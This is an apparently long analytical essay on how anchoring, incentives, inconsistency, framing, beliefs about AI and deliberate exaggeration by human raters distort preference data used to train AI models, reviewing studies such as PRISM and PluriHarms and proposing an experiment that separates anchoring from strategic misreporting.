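Showing workers an AI's answer saves time but may influence their own answers. Workers may accept the AI's answer because it anchors them, because accepting is quick, or because they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

Such trust can be sensible. Suppose an AI gives the right yes-or-no label 95% of the time, a worker is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability

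(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

The worker should usually defer to the AI, even after careful thought. A developer who then counts their agreement as independent confirmation is mistaken, but the worker has done nothing wrong.

In the emissions experiment, such trust was not justified, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. All the workers saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes on their own. Some may have accepted a wrong value because they misunderstood the rules in a way that matched the suggestion.

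Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three AI suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how workers handled the next seven. Three early mistakes should have made workers more sceptical if they noticed the mistakes and based their trust on the AI's record.

A bonus for accuracy had no clear effect either. This is only weak evidence against saving effort as the main cause, because the bonus was small and could not help workers who did not understand the rules. It paid £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of workers, an average of 7.5 pence per person.

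Workers' attitudes towards AI mattered more. About a week before the task, 1,230 of them had completed a survey on AI and automation, and they had no obvious reason to connect the two. Those with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more correct values. The link may reflect trust, but the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between workers could explain it. Scepticism also helped accuracy here because so many of the suggestions were wrong.

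A hypothetical sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct values, while a hypothetical truster catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct values. If four of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 74% of the suggestions correctly and the truster 73%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic judges 80% correctly and the truster 89%.

*PolERo* (2026) is a dataset of evasive political answers in Romanian. Annotators had to classify each answer from the original text and check a summary written by GPT-5.4. The researchers planted 60 false summaries to test whether people were reading the source. The annotators caught 58 and marked none of the other summaries as inconsistent, which is good evidence that they were paying attention. However, if the planted errors were more obvious than a model's natural mistakes, the test doesn't show that the annotators would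 have caught those mistakes too.

The three explanations predict different reactions when the client changes the task:

| Change to the task | Anchoring | Saving effort | Justified trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay much more for accuracy | Little change | Workers accept fewer wrong suggestions | Workers check more only where they may do better than the AI |
| Make accepting as much work as rejecting | No change | Workers accept fewer suggestions | No change |
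| Tell workers truthfully that a suggestion is random | Some influence remains | Workers still accept it if nobody checks | The influence disappears |
| Ask for an answer before showing the suggestion | The first answer is careful and unaffected | The first answer is careless | The first answer is careful, and workers switch mainly when unsure |

Delaying the suggestion until the worker has answered is the most useful change for preference data, because the suggestion cannot have influenced that first answer. Comparing first answers with those of workers who saw the suggestion immediately shows how strongly it influences answers. The worker's second answer is harder to interpret, since people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

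Developers can plant wrong suggestions only when there is a known right answer, and there is none when raters are asked which of two replies they prefer. The developer can instead randomly tell some raters that an AI prefers reply A and others that it prefers reply B. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second choose A, the suggestion has shifted answers by 15 percentage points. Raters also have less reason to trust the suggestion on this kind of question, because an AI may predict better than a rater what most people like or what the client wants, but is unlikely to predict better what the rater likes.

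### Paying people to check a reliable AI

Checking an AI's work becomes less rewarding as the AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon to show how quickly the cost of motivating workers can rise. In their model, an AI makes a mistake with probability p, and a worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the worker catches a mistake with probability e, and the effort costs them e²/2.

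If the client pays R for each correct final answer, the worker maximises

R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2

The best effort is e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, the client must therefore pay 0.8/p for each correct answer:

| AI's error rate | Payment per correct answer | Average payment per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.84 |
| 5% | 16 | 15.84 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 |

The effort costs the worker only 0.32. Almost all the payment goes to answers that the AI would have got right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero, although a cleverer rule can slow the growth. The result also covers rules that pay for agreement with other workers.

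Their solution is to plant tasks in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and pay workers a bonus for correcting it. If a share ρ of tasks are planted and the bonus is b, the worker chooses effort e to maximise ρbe − e²/2, which gives e = ρb. With 5% of tasks planted and a bonus of 16, effort is again 0.8, but the average bonus is only 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 per task, however reliable the AI is. The client must also pay for making the planted tasks and any basic wage.

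Yin and colleagues tested the method by simulation, using data from an election survey and a study of proteins. They estimate that it would cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%. Those savings assume that workers respond to incentives exactly as the formulas predict and that they know the error rate, the share of planted tasks and the bonus. The emissions experiment gives some reason to doubt that workers would respond this way, since its workers barely responded to a bonus, although that bonus was small and only the top 10% could win it.

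The method also works only if workers can't recognise a planted task without checking it. Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes that the AI really made and people corrected, but such mistakes are difficult to reuse in preference data. A developer can pair a good reply with nonsense to catch raters who click at random, but raters can spot the nonsense at a glance. A rater could collect the bonus on every such pair and still accept the AI's choice whenever the two replies are close.

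### Judging unpaid users by their choices

Chatbot companies also collect comparisons by sometimes showing users two replies and asking them to click the better one. These users aren't doing it for pay, but they may click carelessly, and some may care about the outcome. People who want a particular model to win can manipulate public sites where anyone can vote for the better of two models' answers.

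A company can't easily screen its users or ask them the same question twice to check their consistency. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing them two replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and judging them by how often they choose the stronger model's reply. Attentive users should choose it more than half the time, while those who click at random should choose it about half the time.

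Let μ be the share of comparisons in which people who judge carefully prefer A, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The probability that the user chooses A is

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user chooses A 80% of the time and a half-attentive one 65% of the time. Suppose half of users are fully attentive and the other half click at random. A user who chooses A in 16 of 20 comparisons has about a 98% chance of being attentive, while one who chooses A in ten has about a 1% chance. The company can use such estimates to keep only the answers of attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained.

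The method needs outside information about μ. A user who chooses A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or only 20% attentive with μ at 1, and no one can tell which from the choices alone. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. But with 50 comparisons and a true value of 0.6, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points. For a user who chooses A 55% of the time, an estimate of 0.55 would imply full attention, while 0.7 would imply only 25% attention.

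Even with a perfect estimate of μ, the method measures agreement with the usual preference for A, which is not quite the same as attention. If the company randomises the sides, the method will correctly give low scores to users who always click on the left. But users who always click on the longer reply will look attentive if A tends to write more. So will a user who recognises A's style and always votes for it out of loyalty. A careful user who honestly prefers B's plainer style will look like a random clicker, because the model doesn't allow for attentive users who usually prefer B.

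When μ differs between users, Cai and Li suggest grouping them or taking their prompts into account. This would help if A is better at code and B at poetry, but a user whose tastes differ from those of others asking similar questions would still count as inattentive.

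## Audits of preference datasets used for AI

Judging raters by how often they agree with others penalises people with unusual tastes. An audit can avoid this by checking whether each rater's answers are consistent with each other. If someone gives the same reply two very different scores, at least one score poorly reflects what that person prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues applied this idea to two public datasets and found many inconsistent answers. But they did not look for strategic misreporting, and their method can give a strategic rater more influence.

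### Two scores for the same reply

One of the datasets, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot replies. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which collected harm ratings from 100 US residents. Each person rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. Ghafouri and colleagues chose these datasets because the same person had often rated similar items, which is rare in preference data.

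They found similar prompts using software that converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gives each pair of prompts a similarity score, with 1 for identical prompts. They required a score of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the rater's two ratings were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within raters.

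By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The paper also states that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 20% overall. The 56% probably comes from a set of 43,933 pairs in the appendix, 55% of which were inconsistent.

Many of these pairs are poor evidence of unstable preferences. In the larger PRISM set, the inconsistency rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If changes in wording were the main cause, identical prompts should have produced fewer inconsistencies. A likelier cause is that the replies differed, since a rater with stable preferences would still score a good answer higher than a bad one. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the smaller set, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies.

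The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem, because more than half of its pairs joined prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered unequally harmful. Their counts imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues considered worse.

For a stricter test, they kept only the PRISM cases in which the same rater had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They sorted these cases into four categories after considering the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference.

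| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

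The greeting is the most convincing case, because it is hard to imagine a view about greetings that would justify both 10 and 100. But as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, the percentages describe only cases already selected for a large difference, so they do not mean that 57% of PRISM answers are non-attitudes.

The categories are also the researchers' own interpretations. They used the content of each case to choose its category, so some link between the two was bound to appear. They nevertheless present such a link as support for their scheme, noting that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes.

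Some cases may have other explanations. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but do not mention matching the earlier conversation. One rater gave both 100 and 50 to a reply that politely acknowledged the user's thanks. Both scores could make sense if the earlier advice was good in one conversation and poor in the other. A rater who clicked anywhere on the scale to finish sooner could also have produced the large swings.

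Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness can't fully explain the inconsistencies, since they persist among people who pass attention checks. PluriHarms had three such checks, each asking for a score within a stated range, and Li and colleagues excluded the eight of 108 people who failed any of them. These checks detect people who have stopped reading, but not those who read a prompt and then choose a number without much thought.

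### The same harmful request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test whether wording affected the scores. Their software found seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent.

| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
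|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one reactor prompt and 0 to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues take these differences as direct evidence that people construct their judgments from the wording they are shown.

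The app prompts are weaker evidence than they seem. More than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the average scores for the two wordings differed by only about one point, so the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Some raters may have found the first wording more alarming and others the second, but random fluctuation in scores would produce the same pattern.

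To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how much people's scores change when the wording stays the same. If 20% of raters gave two identical app prompts scores more than 30 points apart, the wording would explain almost none of the 22.2%. PluriHarms can't provide this baseline because it has no repeated prompts. Its raters also saw the prompts in random order during a session that typically lasted about an hour, so tiredness or the preceding prompts could have affected either score.

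The reactor prompts produced a shift of 15 points in one direction, which random fluctuation is less likely to explain. But the prompts may not be equivalent. For each of several thousand requests, Li and colleagues had an AI write 11 versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and they kept at most two. Two very similar prompts in the dataset may therefore be versions of one request that the AI wrote to differ in harm. One reactor prompt stresses a rapid increase in reactivity and the other stresses maximum power, so a rater could reasonably see sabotage in the first and reckless engineering in the second.

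In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues decided which prompt was worse, and 7.9% of ratings went the opposite way by more than 15 points. They interpret these ratings as likely non-attitudes, but some raters may have disagreed with their ordering. The prompts in one pair asked about objects people use to injure themselves, and the one they considered milder added that the user wanted to avoid the risks, which a suspicious rater might see as an excuse.

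The follow-up survey adds little. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts, and one pair showed a significant difference (p = 0.025). About 13% of participants (two people) changed a score by 15 points or more. Yet the reported averages imply a shift of about 26 points for one pair, which two people out of 15 could hardly have caused.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that PluriHarms ratings contain a good deal of stable information. Average scores rose with the harm level the AI had targeted (rank correlation 0.59). When GPT-4.1 received examples of one rater's scores, it predicted that person's other scores with an average error of about 19 points, compared with 25 when it relied on pooled scores. The examples would not have helped if raters had answered at random. But a rater could be predictable because of a real opinion, a habit of using one end of the scale, or consistent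 exaggeration.

The design also doesn't test for anchoring. All raters saw the same examples at the ends of the scale, a question about the weather at 0 and one about child trafficking at 100. If these examples pulled all the scores in one direction, each rater would still look consistent.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would use. Since PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, they measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

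inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

Three language models assigned the themes, and the researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on. They interpreted a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are also more permissive, so their inconsistency is not neutral noise. They report that removing these raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

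The appendix does not quite support the 18.6% figure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted scores above 50 as votes for "harmful". Compared with draws from all the raters, draws from only the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and draws from only the less consistent half changed 11. If the test covered all 150 prompts, 17 is 11%, and only the two counts added together, 28, come close to 18.6%. The filter also removed half the raters rather than a few outliers, and the researchers don't report how many labels would change if they removed a random half.

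The ratio can penalise careful raters. Suppose a theme has five prompts that range from mild to severe. One rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800, and another gives all five a 90, a variance of zero. If both raters' scores have a variance of 800 across the whole dataset, the first rater has a ratio of 1 and the second has a ratio of 0. Ghafouri and colleagues would interpret the first rater's preferences as weak and the second's as stable, although the first may have done exactly what Li and colleagues asked.

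This could also explain why "consistent" raters gave higher scores. Someone who scores everything about weapons or child safety near the top of the scale will have a high average and little variation within those themes. The ratio is the same whether that rater sincerely holds strict views, is being cautious, or wants to make an AI refuse more requests.

A developer might do better to rewrite the questions on the worst themes than to remove the worst raters. The researchers found almost no link between the ratio and raters' age, politics, personality or the other traits they tested. In their model, lasting differences between raters account for only about 11% of the remaining variation in the ratio, while differences between themes account for about half.

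### The consistent exaggerator

The four categories leave out strategic misreporting, and a rater who exaggerates in the same way each time passes every consistency test. In the example below, five raters score one reply for harm twice, with slightly different wording each time. The developer accepts a rater only if the two scores differ by at most 15 points.

| Rater | Private view | First score | Second score | Average | Passes |
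|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 | 45 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | 45 | 35 | 55 | 45 | No |
| 3 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 | Yes |
| 4 | 55 | 40 | 70 | 55 | No |
| 5 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |

The raters' private views average 50. Rater 5 exaggerates by 40 points, which raises the mean of all five ratings to 58. When the developer drops raters 2 and 4, who were both honest, rater 5's weight in the mean grows from a fifth to a third, and the mean rises to (40 + 50 + 100) / 3 = 63.3. If rater 5 had been honest, the filtered mean would have been 50, so the filter causes no error here unless someone misreports.

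Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight instead of dropping them. If raters 2 and 4 count half as much as the others, the mean is 60 and rater 5 has a quarter of the total weight. The median of the raters' averages is 50 with or without the filter.

A strategic rater can also fail the test if the screen shows other people's scores. The rater who privately scored a reply at 66 entered 90 to offset a displayed average of 60. If the same reply appeared later with an average of 70, the rater's best entry would be 5 × 66 − 4 × 70 = 50. An auditor would see a 40-point gap on identical content and probably record a non-attitude or a constructed preference, although the rater has a fixed opinion and is deliberately misreporting it.

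Raters who know about the filter have a new reason to misreport for pay. They can look consistent most easily by giving everything the same score or by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer reply. A rater following such a rule would make the same choices when questions were repeated or the replies were reordered. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to hide the repeats among at least 20 other items, which makes the repeats harder to remember but doesn't stop a rater from following a rule.

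Ghafouri and colleagues do warn that consistency alone doesn't make an answer valid, and they leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

PluriHarms raters probably rarely exaggerated to influence the outcome. They earned $15 an hour for what looked like an academic survey and had no obvious way to influence a product. The risk of such exaggeration is greater in public consultations.

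Repeated questions are still worth including because they give the baseline that PluriHarms lacks. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost. But an auditor looking for strategic misreporting must also vary how the answers will be used, for example by aggregating them with a median instead of a mean.

### Ratings that disagree with rankings

A developer can also compare answers given in two formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), an early example, compared ratings of single replies with direct choices between the same replies. It converted each pair of ratings into a ranking and counted the two formats as consistent only if the ranking matched the direct choice. If reply A was rated 6 and reply B was rated 4, for example, A also had to win the direct comparison. Equal ratings counted as a tie.

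A mismatch between ratings and direct comparisons can arise without any change of mind, though it resembles the preference reversals that Slovic took as evidence of constructed preferences. Suppose a rater values reply A at 5.4 and reply B at 4.6, but the scale allows only whole numbers. Both replies get a 5, while A wins the direct comparison, and the definition counts this as a disagreement. The definition also matches answers by the pair of replies without specifying who gave the answers, so unless the same person answered in both formats, a mismatch may only show that two people disagree.

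Strategic misreporting can also cause mismatches, because people can gain by exaggerating when ratings are averaged but not when a majority vote decides between two replies. A developer could check for this by asking the same people both to rate replies and to choose between them, and telling some of them that only the median rating will count. Mismatches caused by exaggeration should become rarer in that group, while those caused by rounding or the format itself should not.

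### Teaching raters how to answer

The wording and training that raters receive can change their answers even when researchers know what the raters are supposed to want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then chose between short stretches of driving. Because the researchers had fixed the goal, as in the induced-value experiments with tokens, a difference between groups should reflect how people turned that goal into a choice.

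There are at least two sensible ways to make the choice. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. Path A spends three moves driving away from it and picks up one coin. Path B spends three moves driving towards it.

| Path | Points during the three moves | Moves left | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 9 | −2 + 50 − 9 = 39 |
| B | −3 | 3 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 |

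A rater who counts points so far can prefer a different option from a rater who judges the quality of the decisions. Most RLHF methods for tasks with many steps assume that raters count points, but without any coaching, participants' choices were more consistent with judging the quality of the decisions.

The researchers first displayed one of the two quantities beside each path, without telling people to use it. Choices moved towards whichever quantity was displayed, in groups of about 40 people (p < 0.01 for both). Training people to calculate one quantity had the same effect, though with only ten people in each group. When people trained in one game and made choices in another, the training on counting points carried over, but the training on decision quality did not. Participants found the decision-quality training harder to follow, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

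Changing only the question had smaller effects. Nine people in each group saw one of three versions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices towards counting points (p < 0.05), but asking about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a new wording significantly affected a measure that the researchers had not meant to influence. The statistical tests compared individual answers, and each group had nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have strongly affected the results.

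Not all of these results are framing effects. "Immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" mean different things, so a person may sincerely answer A to one question and B to the other. Displaying the numbers is closer to a framing effect, because the question and the paths stayed the same, but the numbers also gave people information that was tedious to work out.

A trained rater is not misreporting either, because applying a learned rule is part of the job, much like following company policy. But the developer can no longer treat the answers as evidence of what the person would have chosen without the lesson. Closer agreement with the rule also did not always help. After people learned to count points, their answers produced a worse driver than the control group's did. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness in learning from that kind of judgment.

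### What raters believe about the AI

A rater's answer can also depend on how competent the AI seems. Suppose a fast route saves time worth 5 points, a crash loses 100, and a slow, safe route is worth 0. A rater who thinks the AI has a 1% chance of crashing on the fast route expects 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 points from it and prefers it. If a rater with the same values thinks the chance is 10%, the fast route is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 points, and the rater prefers the slow one.

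Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first saw the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster and a more cautious drive, both legal. The instructions said that their answers would help improve a self-driving car.

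People who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Each group had 46 participants, chosen from 259 after quality checks removed more than two fifths of them. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. If a crash video changes how confident people feel, the groups' remaining answers may not be comparable.

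A participant who would enjoy the faster ride but chooses the cautious one because this car might crash is trying to influence training, which resembles the outcome motive. But the choice isn't misreporting if the question is how this car should learn to drive, which the instructions suggested it was. It would be misreporting only if the developer wanted to know which ride people would like best from a competent driver.

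The crash could also have worked as a frame by making people nervous. A researcher could separate mood from belief by showing everyone the same crash and truthfully telling half of them that a different driving system from the one they are training caused it. If both halves prefer caution equally, mood is the better explanation. If only those who think they are training the car that crashed prefer caution, they are responding to what they believe about that car.

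Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an AI's known limits. In their simulations of a simple navigation task, accurate beliefs about the AI gave the best result at three of the four levels of AI reliability they tried. At the other level, raters who wrongly assumed a perfect AI did better. Correcting raters' beliefs removes one source of disagreement between them, but it also gives a strategic rater more information about how an answer will affect the outcome.

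### Raters under strain

Answers might also shift because the work is distressing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preference ratings. The evidence of strain itself comes mainly from content moderation.

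The proposed effect would remain after averaging, because collecting more answers under the same conditions would only measure the shifted preference more precisely. If raters are under strain for a fraction f of comparisons, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With illustrative values of f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points. A comforting reply that would have won 50% of comparisons now wins 53%, and the reward model gives it an advantage of ln(53/47), about 0.12.

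The answers of raters who share an employer and a workload may also shift together, which makes a large dataset less informative than its size suggests. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, provide about as much independent information as 48 unrelated raters. High agreement between raters would not rule out the problem, because people under the same strain may agree.

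Strain may affect a rater's answers consistently while it lasts, whereas a rater who rushes to finish an unpleasant batch is acting on the pay motive. Rushing should make answers less careful on every topic. The proposed effect of strain should appear mainly on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss, and should grow as the rater sees more disturbing material.

Testing whether emotional strain changes raters' judgments requires records that outsiders rarely have, such as which rater saw what and in which order. Even with those records, a change in judgments over time could come from a change in the tasks. A developer could randomly give some raters more distressing batches than others, within limits that protect them, and then have everyone compare the same replies. If the groups differ only on emotional prompts, strain is a plausible cause. But the raters might also have learned from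 the batches what such conversations require, so the developer should repeat the comparison after a rest, which should reduce the effect of strain but not of learning.

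## One experiment that varies both the framing and the raters' influence

Researchers have usually varied either what people see or what their answers affect. In Norwich, Bateman and colleagues varied only the prices and their order, and acknowledged that framing effects and strategic answering would produce the same pattern. An experiment that varies both what people see and what their answers affect could distinguish the two explanations. The design below is a proposal with illustrative scores.

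### The design and its predictions

Raters score replies for harm from 0 to 100 in groups of five. The researcher first collects many scores for each reply and picks two sets of four, one averaging 30 and the other 70. A coin toss decides which set the fifth rater joins, and that rater sees the set's average before scoring.

The researcher also randomly assigns each rater to one of three rules. Under the first, the final score is the mean of the five scores. Under the second, it is their median. Under the third, the researcher studies the rater's score but doesn't count it towards any result. Raters must care about the final score under the first two rules, so the developer could promise to train a public model on it. Everyone gets the same flat pay, so only the motive to influence the outcome varies. Each rater keeps one rule throughout, because participants who trained an AI in experiments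 by Treiman and colleagues kept playing differently after the training ended.

Raters also score a few replies twice. The screen shows no number either time, because a rater with no opinion might copy a displayed number both times and look consistent.

The table shows what a rater whose private view is 50 would enter after seeing 30 and after seeing 70. Anchoring is assumed to move the score 30% of the way to the number the rater saw, and contrast to move it equally far in the opposite direction.

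| Cause | Mean | Median | Not used | Two scores with no number shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | Close together |
| Anchoring | 44, 56 | 44, 56 | 44, 56 | Close together |
| Exaggeration | 100, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 if honest | Close together |
| Contrast | 56, 44 | 56, 44 | 56, 44 | Close together |
| Non-attitude | No steady value | No steady value | No steady value | Often far apart |

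To combine these into one estimate, the researcher first calculates the effect of the number under each rule:

effect = average score after seeing 70 − average score after seeing 30

The estimate of exaggeration is then a difference of differences:

effect under the mean − effect under the median

If every rater is anchored, this is 12 − 12 = 0. If every rater exaggerates, it is −100 − 0 = −100.

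The subtraction also works when the two causes cancel out. Suppose 90% of raters are anchored and 10% exaggerate. Under the mean, the effect is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8, so the number seems to make almost no difference. Under the median, the effect is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the difference of differences is −10. The researcher can confirm the exaggeration by looking for scores of 0 and 100, which should be much more common under the mean.

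The experiment needs replies that raters place near the middle of the scale. Strategic raters whose view is 76 or higher, or 24 or lower, would enter the same extreme score after either number and contribute nothing to the estimate.

### How people vote under a median

The estimate assumes that raters stop exaggerating under the median, but laboratory experiments suggest that many don't. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, gave each participant a position between 0 and 20 and paid more the closer the group's result came to it. Participants voted in groups of 21 by naming a number. When the result was the mean, 44% of votes were at the end of the scale on the voter's own side and 9% were honest. When it was the median, no vote could do better than an honest one, whatever the others did, yet only about 20% of votes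 were honest. Many of the rest lay on the voter's own side of the previous result, as if people were still trying to pull the result towards their own position.

Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found a similar pattern in groups of five who divided a budget among three projects. About 6% of votes were honest under the mean and 19% under a median rescaled to fit the budget. Because of the rescaling, a few participants could have gained by misreporting, but none of them worked out how.

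Subtracting the effect under the median therefore also removes the exaggeration of raters who exaggerate under both rules, so the experiment will understate how common exaggeration is. The researcher can reduce this problem by making raters worse off if they exaggerate under the median. When Puppe and Rollmann's participants knew everyone's preferences, those in the deciding position voted honestly 42% of the time, compared with 19% for the others.

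Suppose the four earlier scores are 0, 0, 60 and 60, which average 30. The fifth rater's view is 50.

| Rater enters | Final score under the mean | Final score under the median |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 50 |
| 100 | 44 | 60 |

Exaggerating moves the final score 10 points closer to the rater's view under the mean and 10 points further away under the median. Earlier scores of 40, 40, 100 and 100 produce the same effects for an average of 70. To notice this, raters need to see the four scores as well as their average under every rule.

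### The number of raters

A hypothetical 2-by-2 version has two numbers, two rules and n raters in each of the four cells. Each rater scores one reply, and scores have a standard deviation of 25. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

The difference of differences combines four averages, so its standard error is

√(4 × 25² / n) = 50 / √n

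The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains that 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a 5-point interaction, setting 5 = 2.8 × 50/√n gives n = 784 raters per cell, or 3,136 in all. The main effect of the number, averaged over both rules, has a standard error of only 25/√n, so detecting a 5-point effect takes 196 raters per cell, or 784 in all. The full design has three rules and six cells, and would need 4,704 raters at 784 per cell.

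A researcher who recruited only 196 people per cell would have about a 29% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in differences. If the estimate from such a small study were statistically significant, it would probably be too large. In Gelman's example, where the power is 10%, the significant estimates average more than three times the true effect.

For replies that raters place near 50, a 5-point difference of differences means that about 5% of raters exaggerate as far as the scale allows. If the median removes only 70% of a 5-point exaggeration effect, the difference shrinks to 3.5 points and the required sample size rises to 1,600 per cell. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, also warns that studies need larger samples when a second factor weakens an effect without eliminating it. It describes a common mistake, which here would be to conclude that the mean and the median differ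 because the effect is significant only under the mean, without testing the difference itself.

Earlier experiments of this kind have been much smaller. Schläpfer and Bräuer crossed three features of their otter survey and had 459 respondents in Zurich. Pooling over one of the features leaves about 115 people per cell, enough to detect a difference of differences of roughly half a standard deviation, which would be 13 points on the harm scale.

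The experiment needs far fewer raters if each one scores more replies. Suppose each rater scores five replies after a low number and five after a high one, and any two scores from the same rater have a correlation of 0.3. Comparing each rater's two averages then reduces the number needed to about 110 raters per rule. If a few raters who exaggerate fully cause the whole effect, raters differ more in how they respond to the number, and the experiment needs closer to 260 per rule. But raters who see the numbers switch between low and high may guess what the experiment is about.

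### Checks on what raters believe

Raters may not understand the rule, so the researcher can quiz them on how the final score in the table above changes if the rater enters 100 instead of 50. Everyone should learn both rules and take the quiz before random assignment. If the researcher instead tested each group on its own rule and dropped those who failed, the group with the harder rule would lose more people and the groups would no longer be comparable.

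Raters may understand the rule for combining scores without believing that the researchers will follow it, so after scoring, they should say how likely they think it is that the researchers will combine the scores as promised. Schläpfer and Bräuer, who found no consistent effect from their wording, suggest studying how people reason aloud as they answer. A researcher could do this with a small number of raters.

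Items with assigned values make a null result easier to interpret. At the end of the session, the researcher tells raters to treat 50 as their own view of a reply and pays a bonus that grows as the final score approaches 50. Raters who exaggerate on these items when the final score is the mean, but not on ordinary replies, evidently know how to use the averaging rule and either care little about the model or prefer to be honest. Raters who exaggerate on neither may not have realized that exaggerating could move the score toward their view.

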